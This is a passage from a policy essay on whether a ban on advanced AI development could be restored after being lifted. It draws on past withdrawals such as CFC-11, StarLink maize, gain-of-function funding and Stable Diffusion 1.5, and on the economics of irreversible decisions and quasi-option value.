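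The formula also treats g as fixed, although the ban itself would change it. A ban on research into better training methods should slow the fall in the compute needed, and lifting the ban should speed it up again. Suppose, for illustration, that g is 2 under a research ban and 6 without one, though nobody has observed g under a ban. If the ban stays in force, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP stays out of reach of a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP for 6.6 years. If a government instead lifts the ban for two years, the compute needed falls by a factor of 36, which would have taken more than five years under the ban. Once restored, the ban stays enforceable for only about another year and a half.

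The most important assumption is that no copy of the weights has escaped, because the rest of the calculation is irrelevant for a model whose weights have. The next most important is g, because estimates of it differ so much and the result is so sensitive to it. Raising g from 3 to 60 cuts the cover from 4.2 years to 1.1. At g = 3, M would have to be wrong by a factor of almost 30 to shorten the cover as much. C is uncertain too, but a tenfold error in it changes the cover by about two years at g = 3 and about seven months at g = 60.

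### Comparing the two times

Suppose a government lets a company offer a new model only through the company's own computers. The government needs three months to notice serious harm, one month to decide and the treaty's 120 days to act, or about eight months in all. The first two figures are assumptions, and a slow government could easily take longer.

If developers elsewhere are free to continue, an equally capable open model will probably appear in three to seven months. Once it does, the government can still shut down the original model, but doing so will no longer remove the danger. Even the journalist's estimate of nine months would leave the government only a few weeks to spare. The lag figures start from the day a closed model becomes publicly available, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same level earlier in private, so the government could gain time by testing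 models before release.

If the ban binds all large developers and the weights are safe, eight months is short enough for a recall in every case in the table except the worst, where g is 60 and hidden chips have raised M to 10²⁵. But the restored ban may not last. With M at 10²⁴, it would stay enforceable for about three and a half years at g = 3 and less than six months at g = 60. Before relying on recall as a safeguard, a government would need to know what it could achieve in that time, such as better defences or a wider agreement.

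### Bans that held without total surveillance

A coalition could keep the ban enforceable for longer by lowering M, the cap on private chips, as the number of chips needed falls. To keep pace, it would have to divide M by g every year. At g = 3, a cap of 16 H100s would fall to about five after the first year and below two after the second, and inspectors would then be looking for single machines. This is why some people expect a long ban on AI to require a police state.

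Others reply that bans and heavy regulation have stopped complex technologies for decades without police having to watch everyone. American regulators authorised no new nuclear reactors between 1978 and 2012. Opposition from scientists and activists has kept outdoor research on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, very small. Most countries forbid creating genetically edited babies, and China imprisoned the researcher who announced the first ones in 2018. On this view, innovation depends on a few places that combine capital, skilled people and the prospect of legal profit, and if a ban takes those away, the work usually does not move elsewhere.

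Nuclear power is the example that applies best to training advanced AI. A reactor and a frontier training run both need large, visible facilities, specialised suppliers and investors who expect to sell the product openly. Nuclear power is weaker evidence about bans than it looks, because reactors were never illegal and rising costs and slow growth in demand also discouraged orders. Still, it suggests that g would not stay at its present value once most of the money and talent had left the field, and the police-state argument depends on g staying high. For the two orders of magnitude between 10²⁶ and 10²⁴ to last fifty years, the computation needed could fall by no more than about 9 per cent a year, whereas it now falls by at least two thirds a year.

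None of these examples applies to running a model that people have already copied, because each concerns a technology that every user must build or perform again. A small team used widely available tools to break the prohibition on edited babies before anyone stopped it, but this produced only a few children, and another team would have to repeat the procedure to produce more. Banning geoengineering was also easier than restoring a lifted ban would be, because few companies had customers to lose.

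A ban can appear to hold for years while a major party violates it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention prohibiting biological weapons but went on running a large biological weapons programme in secret.

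## Learning from bans imposed after a technology had spread

Four past attempts to withdraw widely different technologies already in use provide a rough check on these estimates. Governments phased out CFC-11, an industrial gas that damages the ozone layer. Aventis, a crop company, withdrew StarLink, a genetically modified maize, after it turned up in human food. The United States stopped, resumed and again stopped funding certain gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new or stronger properties and can make a pathogen more dangerous. Runway, an AI company, removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator with open weights, from its main host.

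Only in the gain-of-function case was a ban lifted and then reimposed. In the other cases, the restriction came after years of legal use, so enforcers face much the same practical problem.

| | CFC-11 | StarLink maize | Gain-of-function research | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What had been permitted | Production and use | Animal feed and industrial use, from 1998 | Federal funding after review, from 2017 | Download, alteration and copying, from 2022 |
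| How far it had spread | Industry worldwide | About 0.5% of the US crop, but mixed into other maize | Many laboratories, plus published methods and sequences | Users worldwide, many with their own copies |
| When it was withdrawn | Production phased out by 2010 | Late 2000 | Order of May 2025, policy of July 2026 | August 2024 |
| What came back under control | Most production, including much of a later illegal revival | Almost all of the protein in food | Federal money | The original download page |
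| What did not | Gas already in the air and in old foam | Rare traces six years later | Publications, skills and some privately funded work | The copies |
| Main cost | New chemicals, monitoring and policing | Recalls of hundreds of products, years of testing | Suspended research, some of it possibly harmless | Little, since nobody pursued the copies |

### CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required countries to end production of CFC-11 by 2010. Emissions had been falling since the mid-1980s but began to rise again around 2012. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, a researcher at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported the rise, which implied that someone was making the gas illegally.

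*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) located much of the source using frequent measurements from monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The team combined these measurements with weather data and computer models of how plumes travel, as members explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. The results pointed mainly to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than before the rise. Manufacturers had probably used the gas to make insulation foam, according to *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)*, an article by the American environmental group NRDC.

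The Chinese government then cracked down on production. From late 2018 or early 2019, the concentration of CFC-11 measured at remote stations fell markedly faster. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) confirmed that emissions from the region had dropped.

The ban therefore survived a serious violation, but the response was slow, with the public warning coming about six years after the rise began. The additional 7,000 tonnes a year came to some 28,000 tonnes from 2014 to 2017 alone, and the gas stays in the atmosphere for about half a century. The tracing was also incomplete, since illegal production in eastern China explained only about half of the observed increase, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. Two good monitoring stations happened to be downwind of that region,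 and a factory elsewhere might have been much harder to locate.

The slow response did less damage than it might have because illegal foam makers needed a constant supply of newly produced gas, and each new batch added to the evidence in the air. When production stopped, most of the additional emissions stopped too, although foam already made will keep leaking.

### StarLink maize

StarLink maize produced its own insecticide, a protein called Cry9C. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not rule out that the protein caused allergies in people, so in 1998 it approved the maize for animal feed and industrial use only. In September 2000, testing found the maize in human food, at first in corn tortillas, according to a case study from the Pew Charitable Trusts.

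The reaction took weeks. *StarLink Corn*, a risk analysis, records that a major food company began a voluntary recall within days of the first news reports of contamination. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) confirmed it in early October and reported further recalls by the start of November. Aventis gave up its registration before the end of the year.

According to a University of Hawaii bulletin, StarLink made up about 0.5 per cent of the American maize crop in 2000. Farmers planted close to 80 million acres of maize that year, so StarLink would have covered roughly 400,000 acres. The bulletin also includes a claim that up to half the harvest may have been affected, followed by an editor's query about how so small a crop could have done that. The claim has no visible support. The cause of the contamination is clearer. Growers, shippers and processors followed their standard practices,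 which did not keep varieties apart. StarLink was allowed for animals but forbidden for people, and that rule depended on a separation the supply chain did not provide.

Mills then tested yellow maize for seven years. EPA (2008) estimated that exposure had fallen from at most 57 micrograms per person per day in 2000 to 0.007 micrograms in 2006 for people with high exposure. These are somewhat different kinds of estimate, but they differ by a factor of around 8,000, so the fall would still be large even if either figure were well off. In 2006 mills and other buyers tested more than 412 million bushels, and EPA reports that 99.99 per cent were negative, which would leave about 40,000 bushels that were not. Some of those may have been false positives, since government laboratories also investigated whether other proteins could trigger the test.

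In April 2008 EPA reported that further testing for StarLink corn at mills would not better protect public health. Traces had remained for at least six years after the product was withdrawn, though at levels the agency considered harmless. The food industry had recalled hundreds of products, but EPA found no scientific evidence that StarLink had caused allergic reactions.

### Gain-of-function research

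In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of individual projects. A broader policy issued in 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House ordered officials, by executive order, to replace that policy within 120 days and to end federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" immediately. Institutions had already prepared for the 2024 rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

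The government stopped funding much faster than it wrote the new rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued instructions on the order within two days and a further notice on terminating or suspending projects in June. But the replacement policy missed its deadline in early September 2025. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a contractor for NIH, told Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, that he saw no practical reason for the delay. The United States Government (2026) published the policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

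The policy bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. These outcomes include making a biological agent more transmissible, helping it evade vaccines and recreating an extinct one. If research has only the potential to produce such an outcome, agencies can fund it after an independent board has reviewed it. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

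Much of this system did not exist when the policy was published. The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to create the review board, until 17 November to issue guidance, and until mid-January 2027 to put compliance terms into every grant. Until the guidance and the board are in place, the 2025 suspension continues to cover potentially dangerous projects as well. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, describes the agency as still working with others on implementation. For much of 2026, the restriction was stricter than the permanent policy because there was no way to grant exceptions.

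The policy is narrower than a general ban. In it, the United States Government acknowledges that stopping all such work by American organisations would require further legislation. Institutions that take federal money must report privately funded work of this kind, but those that take none are only encouraged to apply similar oversight. Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, is generally still allowed. The policy does not restrict what foreign governments fund.

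None of these rules can take back what scientists have already published. In 2012, for example, two teams described how they had made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets, and both papers remain in print. Later rules can only slow new publications, and the new policy calls for journals to consider stricter review of sensitive manuscripts. A laboratory without funding may also lose tacit knowledge over the years, but published genetic sequences remain available.

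The ban therefore brought funding back under control within weeks, but it did not recover the knowledge that had already spread. It is unclear how much danger controlling the funding removes. Few groups have the staff and high-containment laboratories for the work, and many of them rely on public grants, so cutting those grants probably prevents much of it. Evidence of a secret or foreign project would be hard to obtain.

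### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 appeared in October 2022. Its developers had trained it on images from LAION-5B, an index of billions of pictures on the web. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in that index. LAION, the organisation that made the index, withdrew it at once and released a cleaned version eight months later.

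An older version of Stable Diffusion, which Thiel's group at Stanford University had identified as the most popular model for making explicit images, stayed up longer. Thiel called for the withdrawal of models that could still produce abuse material. In late August 2024, without a government order, Runway removed the model from Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that a researcher had asked the company a few days earlier why the model was still available. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained.

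Other users had copies and put them back on the same website. Comfy-Org, which makes a widely used program for running image models, offers one in *Stable Diffusion v1.5*. It describes the copy as "hash-identical" to Runway's upload, meaning that the two files match bit for bit, and gives ordinary technical reasons for hosting it, such as testing old models. *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, by the user flishh, presents another copy as a mirror of the withdrawn original. The licence had granted everyone an irrevocable right to redistribute the model, subject to limits on its use, so Runway had little legal basis for demanding that such copies be removed.

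Demand seems to have barely fallen. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports more than 3 million monthly downloads of the base model from Hugging Face, months after Runway removed it. Automated programs fetch the same files repeatedly, so probably far fewer people were involved, but they evidently had no trouble finding the model.

Larger studies of image models show how copies can keep a model available after a single website removes it. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) counted 23,947 models advertised for purposes that the major hosting sites prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual content. Platforms had mirrored about 41 per cent of them from other sites, and about 12 per cent were still available after the original platform had banned them. On one archive, 3,820 stored files came from just 424 accounts. When one large platform tightened its rules on 23 April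 2025, a large batch of its models appeared on that archive the next day.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), which covers the models people use to make sexual images of others without consent, gives a higher figure: 63 per cent of the models shared through one archive had been deleted at their source at least once and could still be downloaded. Neither percentage measures the share of deleted models that remain available. Wang and colleagues include models that nobody had banned, and the archive exists to preserve deleted ones. Both counts would also miss any model that vanished completely after deletion.

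Runway made only a mild attempt at recall. Meta tried harder when copies of its language model Llama spread beyond the users it had approved, sending copyright takedown requests to websites that hosted them. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Meta eventually gave up because the copies kept multiplying and some recipients contested the requests.

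### How long each reaction took

The earlier estimate for an AI recall assumed three months to notice serious harm and one month to decide. Noticing took much longer in most of these cases. Atmospheric scientists took about six years to report the CFC-11 rise. StarLink had been on the market for two years before anyone found it in food, though it may not have entered the food supply immediately. Thiel's report came fourteen months after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the removal came eight months later.

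Action was fast where one party held the necessary authority and was willing to use it. Aventis could cancel its own registration, and the White House could stop federal grants. The developer of a hosted AI model has similar authority and can also see how customers use the model, so it might notice misuse sooner than an outside scientist could. Three months still looks optimistic as a default estimate of the time needed to notice a problem, and six to nine months would be closer to what happened in these cases.

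### Features that make a ban enforceable

Five features seem to help such bans work: few producers, bulky inputs, traces that outsiders can detect, cheap substitutes and the absence of exact copying. The entries below are judgements based on the four cases.

| Feature | CFC-11 | StarLink maize | Gain-of-function research | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Mostly, since production needs a chemical plant | Yes, one company held the registration | Partly: many laboratories, few large funders | No, anyone with a copy can supply it |
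| Bulky inputs | Yes, thousands of tonnes | Yes, fields and silos | Partly: special laboratories but tiny samples | No, a file of a few gigabytes |
| Detectable traces | Yes, in the air | Yes, in the grain | Rarely, before publication or an accident | Rarely |
| Cheap substitutes | Yes | Yes, other maize | For some research questions | For most lawful uses |
| No exact copying | Yes | Mostly | No, for sequences and methods | No |

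A single point of control is useful only if the technology still depends on it. Farmers who wanted StarLink had to buy seed each year, so Aventis could end the supply. Many laboratories depend on federal grants in a similar way. Users of Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, needed Runway only once, to download the model, so Runway could not cut them off afterward.

When violations leave detectable traces, an enforcer can correct a ban that has begun to fail. Measurements in two other countries exposed the CFC-11 violation, which neither the ban nor the inspectors on the ground had prevented. StarLink left a protein that a cheap test could find in a truckload of grain. The new policy on gain-of-function research relies instead on scientists' written declarations. The review board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not dangerous. These audits can catch a careless applicant,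 but not a laboratory that never applies.

When a banned technology has substitutes, fewer people have a reason to break the ban. Farmers who lost StarLink corn could plant another variety the next spring. Most of the foam industry switched from CFC-11 to legal alternatives, but some manufacturers evidently still found the banned gas worth buying.

A substitute fails when people want the very thing the ban is meant to stop. Stability AI released version 2.0 of its Stable Diffusion image models in November 2022, after filtering sexual images out of the training data. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) compares how often three search terms for sexual content turned up material made with each version. The 1.x models had at least 179,345 results and the later SDXL models more than 300,000, against 128 for the 2.x models. Part of the difference is due to version 2 being less popular in general. But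 users who wanted sexual images already had an older model that would make them, and they had no reason to delete it when the safer version came out.

The absence of exact copying probably matters most, because it determines what an incomplete recall achieves. With CFC-11 or StarLink, the danger falls roughly in proportion to the amount left. If inspectors close nine illegal factories out of ten, most of the pollution stops. The withdrawal of StarLink almost completely succeeded, because the few bushels that still tested positive in 2006 added almost nothing to what people ate. Suppose that ten million copies of a model exist and a recall destroys 99.99 per cent of them. A thousand copies remain, each as good as the original, and any of their owners can supply everyone else again. Maize also reproduces, but it needs a field and a season, and its traits become diluted as it crosses with other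 varieties.

An incomplete recall of a model file can still reduce some kinds of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, finds that removing a model from the big hosting sites significantly hinders many casual misusers, even though copies survive elsewhere. Removal helps when total harm depends on how many people misuse a model, as with sexual deepfakes, but much less when a single determined group could cause a catastrophe, since that group would look for a surviving copy.

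The CFC-11 case is more relevant to stopping the next advanced AI training run, because both involve few producers and bulky inputs, while the Stable Diffusion 1.5 case is a better comparison for recalling a published model.

### What four cases cannot establish

These four cases are too few to give a reliable success rate for recalls. Three succeeded, or 75 per cent, but even a random sample with that result would fit a true rate anywhere between 19 and 99 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. The count is also debatable, and if gain-of-function research is counted as a failure because the publications survive, the range becomes 7 to 93 per cent. The cases are well-documented examples chosen because their outcomes differ, not a random sample. Adding the Iran nuclear deal or the withdrawals of hosted AI models would change the tally.

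The cases also can't show how much each feature contributes, because there are five features and only four cases, and the features tend to occur together. A product made by the thousand tonnes, for example, usually needs a large plant, has few makers and leaves traces. The argument about exact copying is stronger than the others because it relies on a mechanism that anyone can check, and it would hold without the cases. The argument about substitutes depends more on the cases.

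Runway's removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a weak test of what a determined government could do, because Runway acted voluntarily, the licence allowed redistribution, and Hugging Face let the copies return. A law against possessing the file, with penalties for websites hosting it, would surely have made it harder to find. But neither Runway's removal nor Meta's takedown requests tested whether such a law could stop people who already had the file on their own disks.

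The bans that governments never tried to restore, because they expected to fail, are a bigger gap in the record. A government that regrets lifting a ban will often ask its officials whether restoring it would work. If they say no, it may leave the technology legal and try to limit the damage by other means. The recorded attempts are disproportionately those that looked feasible, so their success rate overstates the chance of restoring a ban on a technology picked without regard to feasibility.

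Undetected violations create a similar bias. The apparent violation of the CFC-11 ban came to light because the gas is easy to measure. If a laboratory secretly continued a forbidden experiment and nothing escaped, the ban would look like a success. Bans on technologies that leave few traces may therefore seem more effective than they are, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed.

Some successful withdrawals are also missing, because a company that quietly withdraws a product before anyone is hurt attracts less research than one whose maize was found in tortillas. Nobody knows how many of these successes there are or whether they would offset the missing failures.

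A fairer sample would start with every case in which a government lifted or loosened a ban on a dangerous technology, rather than with re-bans. For each case, a researcher would find out whether officials later wanted the ban back, whether they tried to restore it, and, if they did, what they could not bring back under control. The researcher would need cabinet papers and agency records to identify governments that considered a re-ban and gave up. The sample would also show how often nobody regretted the relaxation.

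## Calculating how far irreversibility raises the bar

Past re-bans are too few to give a reliable success rate, so a government considering lifting a ban can only roughly estimate its recall probability. It can still work out how much that probability matters. Economists have studied such decisions since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein 2008) describes their example, a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to clear-cut logging. If the authorities preserve the forest, they can still log it if they later learn that the timber is worth more than the wilderness, but they can't restore it if they log it and then learn the opposite. Arrow and Fisher concluded that any estimate of logging's benefits must allow for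 "the loss of options it entails". Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

*Quasi-option value* is the value of what a decision-maker can learn by postponing an irreversible step. Fisher listed three conditions for it: the costs and benefits are uncertain, time will reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the choices is irreversible. Lifting a ban often meets the conditions of uncertainty and irreversibility, but whether time will reduce the uncertainty depends on what people can learn while the ban holds.

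### A two-period example

Suppose a government divides the future into two equal periods. If the technology is safe, each period of legal use brings 10 units of benefit. If it is dangerous, each period of use does 50 units of harm. The government estimates a 10 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous and gives both periods equal weight.

| Choice | Result if safe (90%) | Result if dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
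|---|---|---|---|
| Lift now, with no possibility of recall | 20 | −100 | 8 |
| Lift now, with certain recall after one period | 20 | −50 | 13 |
| Wait one period, learn the truth, then decide | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait one period, learn nothing, then lift | 10 | −50 | 4 |
| Keep the ban for both periods | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A government that ignored the possibility of learning would lift the ban at once, because doing so is worth 8 and the alternatives are worth 4 and 0. But if a period of research would reveal whether the technology is safe, waiting is worth 9. By waiting, the government gives up a benefit of 10 in the likely case that the technology is safe and avoids a loss of 100 in the unlikely case that it is dangerous. The quasi-option value is 5, the difference between the value of waiting with learning (9) and without it (4).

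*Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) restates Arrow and Fisher's model as a rule that an irreversible step is worth taking now only if its expected benefit in the first period exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it in the second. Here the first period of use is worth 4 on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50) and the expected loss from being stuck is 5 (0.1 × 50), so the government should wait.

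Graham-Tomasi points out that economists have used the name for two different quantities. One is this surcharge of 5, which belongs in the decision rule and which he would rename a quasi-option tax. The other is the total gain from being able to learn, which is only 1 here because the government could have had 8 by lifting the ban immediately. That gain is the most the government should pay for the research, since at any higher price it would do better to lift the ban without the research.

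The possibility of recall reduces the surcharge. Suppose a period of legal use always reveals a danger, and the government can then recall the technology with probability r. Lifting now is worth 8 + 5r, which exceeds the other choice's value of 9 once r is above 0.2. Even a recall that would fail three times out of four makes lifting now the better choice in this case, because the two choices were close in value to begin with.

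In practice the government also has to notice the danger. If legal use has a 60 per cent chance of revealing it within the first period, and a recall would then have a 50 per cent chance of working, the calculation should use r = 0.3. Atmospheric scientists took about six years to report the renewed emissions of CFC-11, which suggests that the chance of noticing the danger in time may be lower than the chance of a recall then working.

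### The highest acceptable chance of danger

The 10 per cent is a judgement, and officials will disagree about it. It is often more useful to ask how high the chance of danger could be before lifting the ban became a mistake. Call that chance p. Lifting now is worth 20(1 − p) − p(100 − 50r), and waiting with full learning is worth 10(1 − p). Lifting is better when

p < 10 / (110 − 50r).

If recall is impossible, the government should lift the ban only if the chance of danger is below 9.1 per cent. If recall is certain, the limit rises to 16.7 per cent. Officials who put the chance of danger at 5 per cent or 20 per cent therefore don't need to settle whether recall is possible, because the answer would not change their decision.

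These limits also determine how strong the evidence for safety must be. Someone who starts at even odds needs evidence that is ten times as likely to appear if the technology is safe as if it is dangerous, which lowers the chance of danger to 9.1 per cent. If recall is certain, a ratio of five to one is enough. Working out what could count as such evidence is a separate and harder problem.

Both limits assume that waiting would reveal the truth. If waiting would reveal nothing and there is no recall, the limit is 16.7 per cent, the same as with certain recall and fully informative waiting, because delay would only postpone the same gamble.

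Most cases lie between these extremes. Let w be the chance that, if the technology is dangerous, waiting reveals this while the ban still holds. Waiting and then lifting if no danger has appeared is worth 10(1 − p) − 50p(1 − w), and the limit becomes

p < 10 / (60 + 50(w − r)).

Only the difference between w and r matters. The formula no longer applies when w is less than half of r, because the best alternative to lifting the ban is then to keep it for good. In that case, the limit is 20 / (120 − 50r). The table gives the highest acceptable chance of danger, with the evidence needed, starting from even odds, in brackets.

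| | No recall (r = 0) | Recall works half the time (r = 0.5) | Certain recall (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting always reveals a danger (w = 1) | 9.1% (10 to 1) | 11.8% (7.5 to 1) | 16.7% (5 to 1) |
| Waiting reveals it half the time (w = 0.5) | 11.8% (7.5 to 1) | 16.7% (5 to 1) | 28.6% (2.5 to 1) |
| Waiting teaches nothing (w = 0) | 16.7% (5 to 1) | 21.1% (3.75 to 1) | 28.6% (2.5 to 1) |

Unreliable research therefore weakens the case for waiting. With no recall and a 10 per cent chance of danger, waiting is the better choice only if w is above 0.8. At a 15 per cent chance, w only has to be above 0.13.

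The chance that the technology spreads despite the ban also lowers w. If research is certain to find a danger but there is a 30 per cent chance that the technology spreads in the meantime, w is 0.7, because nobody could act on the discovery if it had spread. A ban that covers research may lower w further, because some dangers may be impossible to find without building the systems that have them. The MIRI draft treaty, for example, would restrict work on more capable AI. Anyone who defends a ban because it gives time to learn should be able to name the research it allows and say what that research could discover.

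### Why two periods understate the effect

Because the example has only two periods, irreversibility at most triples the evidence a government needs. If b is the benefit of each period of safe use and h is the harm of each period of dangerous use, the required odds in favour of safety are (h/b) × (1 + w − r), as long as w is at least half of r. The first factor is 5 in the example and would be 50 if the possible harm were ten times as large. The second factor is always between 0.5 and 2.

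Over a longer horizon a failed recall lets the harm continue for many periods, while waiting still costs only one period of benefit. With ten periods, fully informative waiting and a single attempt at recall after the first period, the required odds are

5 × (1 + 9(1 − r)).

Without recall, the required odds of safety are 50 to 1, so the chance of danger would have to be below 2 per cent. A recall that works half the time lowers the odds to 27.5 to 1, one that works 90 per cent of the time lowers them to 9.5 to 1, and one that always works lowers them to 5 to 1. A reliable recall lowers the odds far more here than in the short example, but a mediocre one still leaves them high. If the harm never ends and the government discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, being unable to recall the technology multiplies the required odds by 21.

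Recall can prevent only the second period's damage, so it doesn't help if the harm in the first period is terminal. This is the case if the first period has already killed the people recall would protect, or released a pathogen that spreads by itself. The government should then set r to zero, however good its inspectors are. It should also replace the −50 with a larger loss, because the −50 covers only one bad period and terminal harm ends everything after it.

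### When the prospect of learning does not favour caution

Arrow, Fisher and Henry established their result for all-or-nothing decisions, or for benefits that rise linearly with use. Later economists asked whether it holds more generally. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) reviews the dispute, which began with Larry Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980).

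Epstein found a mathematical condition that determines whether expecting better information later should lead to a larger or smaller commitment now, and showed that either is possible. In one of his examples, a person divides wealth between spending and saving over three periods, and learns the return on later savings before deciding how much to save then. Saving more now keeps more choices open. But if the person strongly prefers to spend similar amounts in each period, expecting to learn the return leads them to save less now. Knowing the return will help them divide their later spending better, so they can afford to spend more now.

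The most demanding condition comes from Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*. They consider a product whose damage builds up with use, like a greenhouse gas, and ask whether a society that expects science to improve should use less of it today. Better science will let society make wiser choices later, which makes it richer on average and more willing to consume now. But it also makes future choices depend more on what scientists find, and society may want to consume less now to guard against that added uncertainty.

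The second effect outweighs the first if people's *prudence* is more than twice their *risk aversion*. Prudence measures how strongly people save when their future becomes riskier, and risk aversion measures how much they dislike a gamble. The condition applies to a common family of utility functions, and more widely when the risk is small or has only two possible outcomes. For the utility function that economists use most, the condition holds only if the coefficient of relative risk aversion is below 1. Published estimates of that coefficient range from 0.1 to 100, so they do not establish whether the condition holds.

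In this model, irreversibility always adds a further reason for caution. Gollier and colleagues give a numerical example with a coefficient of 0.5, in which scientists will report whether the damage is high or low. If the report is right 70 per cent of the time instead of 50, the best level of present use falls from 10 to 4. If society also cannot remove what it has already released, the best level falls below 2. With a coefficient of 2, the effects of better science and irreversibility conflict, and better science can raise or lower present use depending on how good it already is.

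Narain and colleagues reply that the exceptions are narrow. They argue that the conditions in this literature are sufficient for the effect but not necessary, so the effect can hold where the conditions fail. In their simulations, the savings exception comes from people's reluctance to move consumption between periods, not from risk aversion. They find that the effect holds if benefits simply add up over time, as in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Fisher is defending his own idea here, but the argument fits the decision to lift a ban fairly well, since such decisions are often yes or no and governments usually add up benefits over time. The prudence condition matters more when a government decides how much of a slowly accumulating harm to permit.

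Another of Epstein's examples shows a more practical difficulty, which is that it is not always obvious which choice is more flexible. A firm has to choose how much machinery to buy before it knows what its product will sell for, but it can hire workers afterwards. Buying few machines keeps the firm flexible if workers can easily replace machines, while buying many does so if they cannot.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

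The word "irreversible" is imprecise. Sunstein observes that every choice is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon cannot get the afternoon back. Losing a wisdom tooth is also permanent, but it requires no special precautions.

He distinguishes several more useful meanings of irreversibility. One is that restoring the earlier state would be impossible or extremely expensive, which makes irreversibility part of how serious a harm is. Economists mean a sunk cost, which is money that nobody can recover. People who mourn an extinct species often mean that it was unique and that no amount of money is equivalent to it. Quasi-option value captures the economists' meaning well but is a poor measure of this last one. A government that regards a possible harm as beyond price should say so instead of hiding the judgement in a large negative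 number.

Precautions can also be irreversible. In Sunstein's example of climate policy, money spent on cutting emissions is sunk, and a country that gives up fossil fuels may build nuclear plants, which carry long-lasting risks. Economists have used the same theory to argue both for acting early on climate change and for acting late. Sunstein concludes that the right choice depends on the likelihood and size of the losses on all sides.

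The two-period example already includes one irreversible loss from waiting, the benefit of 10 that the public never receives in the first period if the technology is safe. But waiting can also reduce later benefits, since a patient who dies in the first period without a safe treatment cannot benefit from it in the second. If waiting reduces the second period's benefit by k when the technology is safe, informed waiting is worth 0.9(10 − k). Without recall, that is worse than lifting now if k is above 1.1. If k is 5, half of the second period's benefit, the highest chance of danger at which lifting now is acceptable rises from 9.1 to 13 per cent.

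Lasting losses from delay can justify accepting more risk, but in this example even a large one raises the highest acceptable chance of danger by only about four percentage points. To justify lifting the ban at a much higher chance of danger, an advocate would have to show that the benefits are larger or the possible harm smaller than assumed.

### Slow adoption when time reveals the danger

Real governments can also open a technology to some uses and keep it closed to others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, each sector using it suffers damage, and some of those sectors will be unable to switch back. People learn about this risk only as time passes, and each year without a disaster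 makes them a little more confident that none is coming.

In this model, it is best to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage. Under plausible conditions, adoption speeds up later, once a disaster looks unlikely. In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 per cent initial chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to appear on average, and a 50 per cent chance that any given sector could not switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years.

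With those numbers, learning is very slow. After 20 quiet years, the chance of a disaster has fallen only from 20 to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. Research that found the danger sooner would speed this up.

Surprisingly, a more productive technology can warrant slower adoption. If the new technology raises growth to 3.8 per cent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. One reason is the assumption that a more powerful technology can do more damage. The other is that faster growth makes the distant future more valuable relative to the present, so a short delay matters comparatively little. In the early years, however, a more productive technology can warrant faster adoption.

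Private firms would adopt the technology faster than this, because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes could slow them, but a single tax rate for the whole economy might leave the most dangerous sectors adopting first. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaving the others free to adopt it. They prove that some version of this rule improves on having no regulation.

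The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrative, and they depend on the assumption that people learn just as fast whether many sectors use the technology or none does. That assumption is reasonable for misuses that experts can recognise from small trials, but much less reasonable for harms that appear only when millions of people rely on a system.

### Faster adoption when only use reveals the danger

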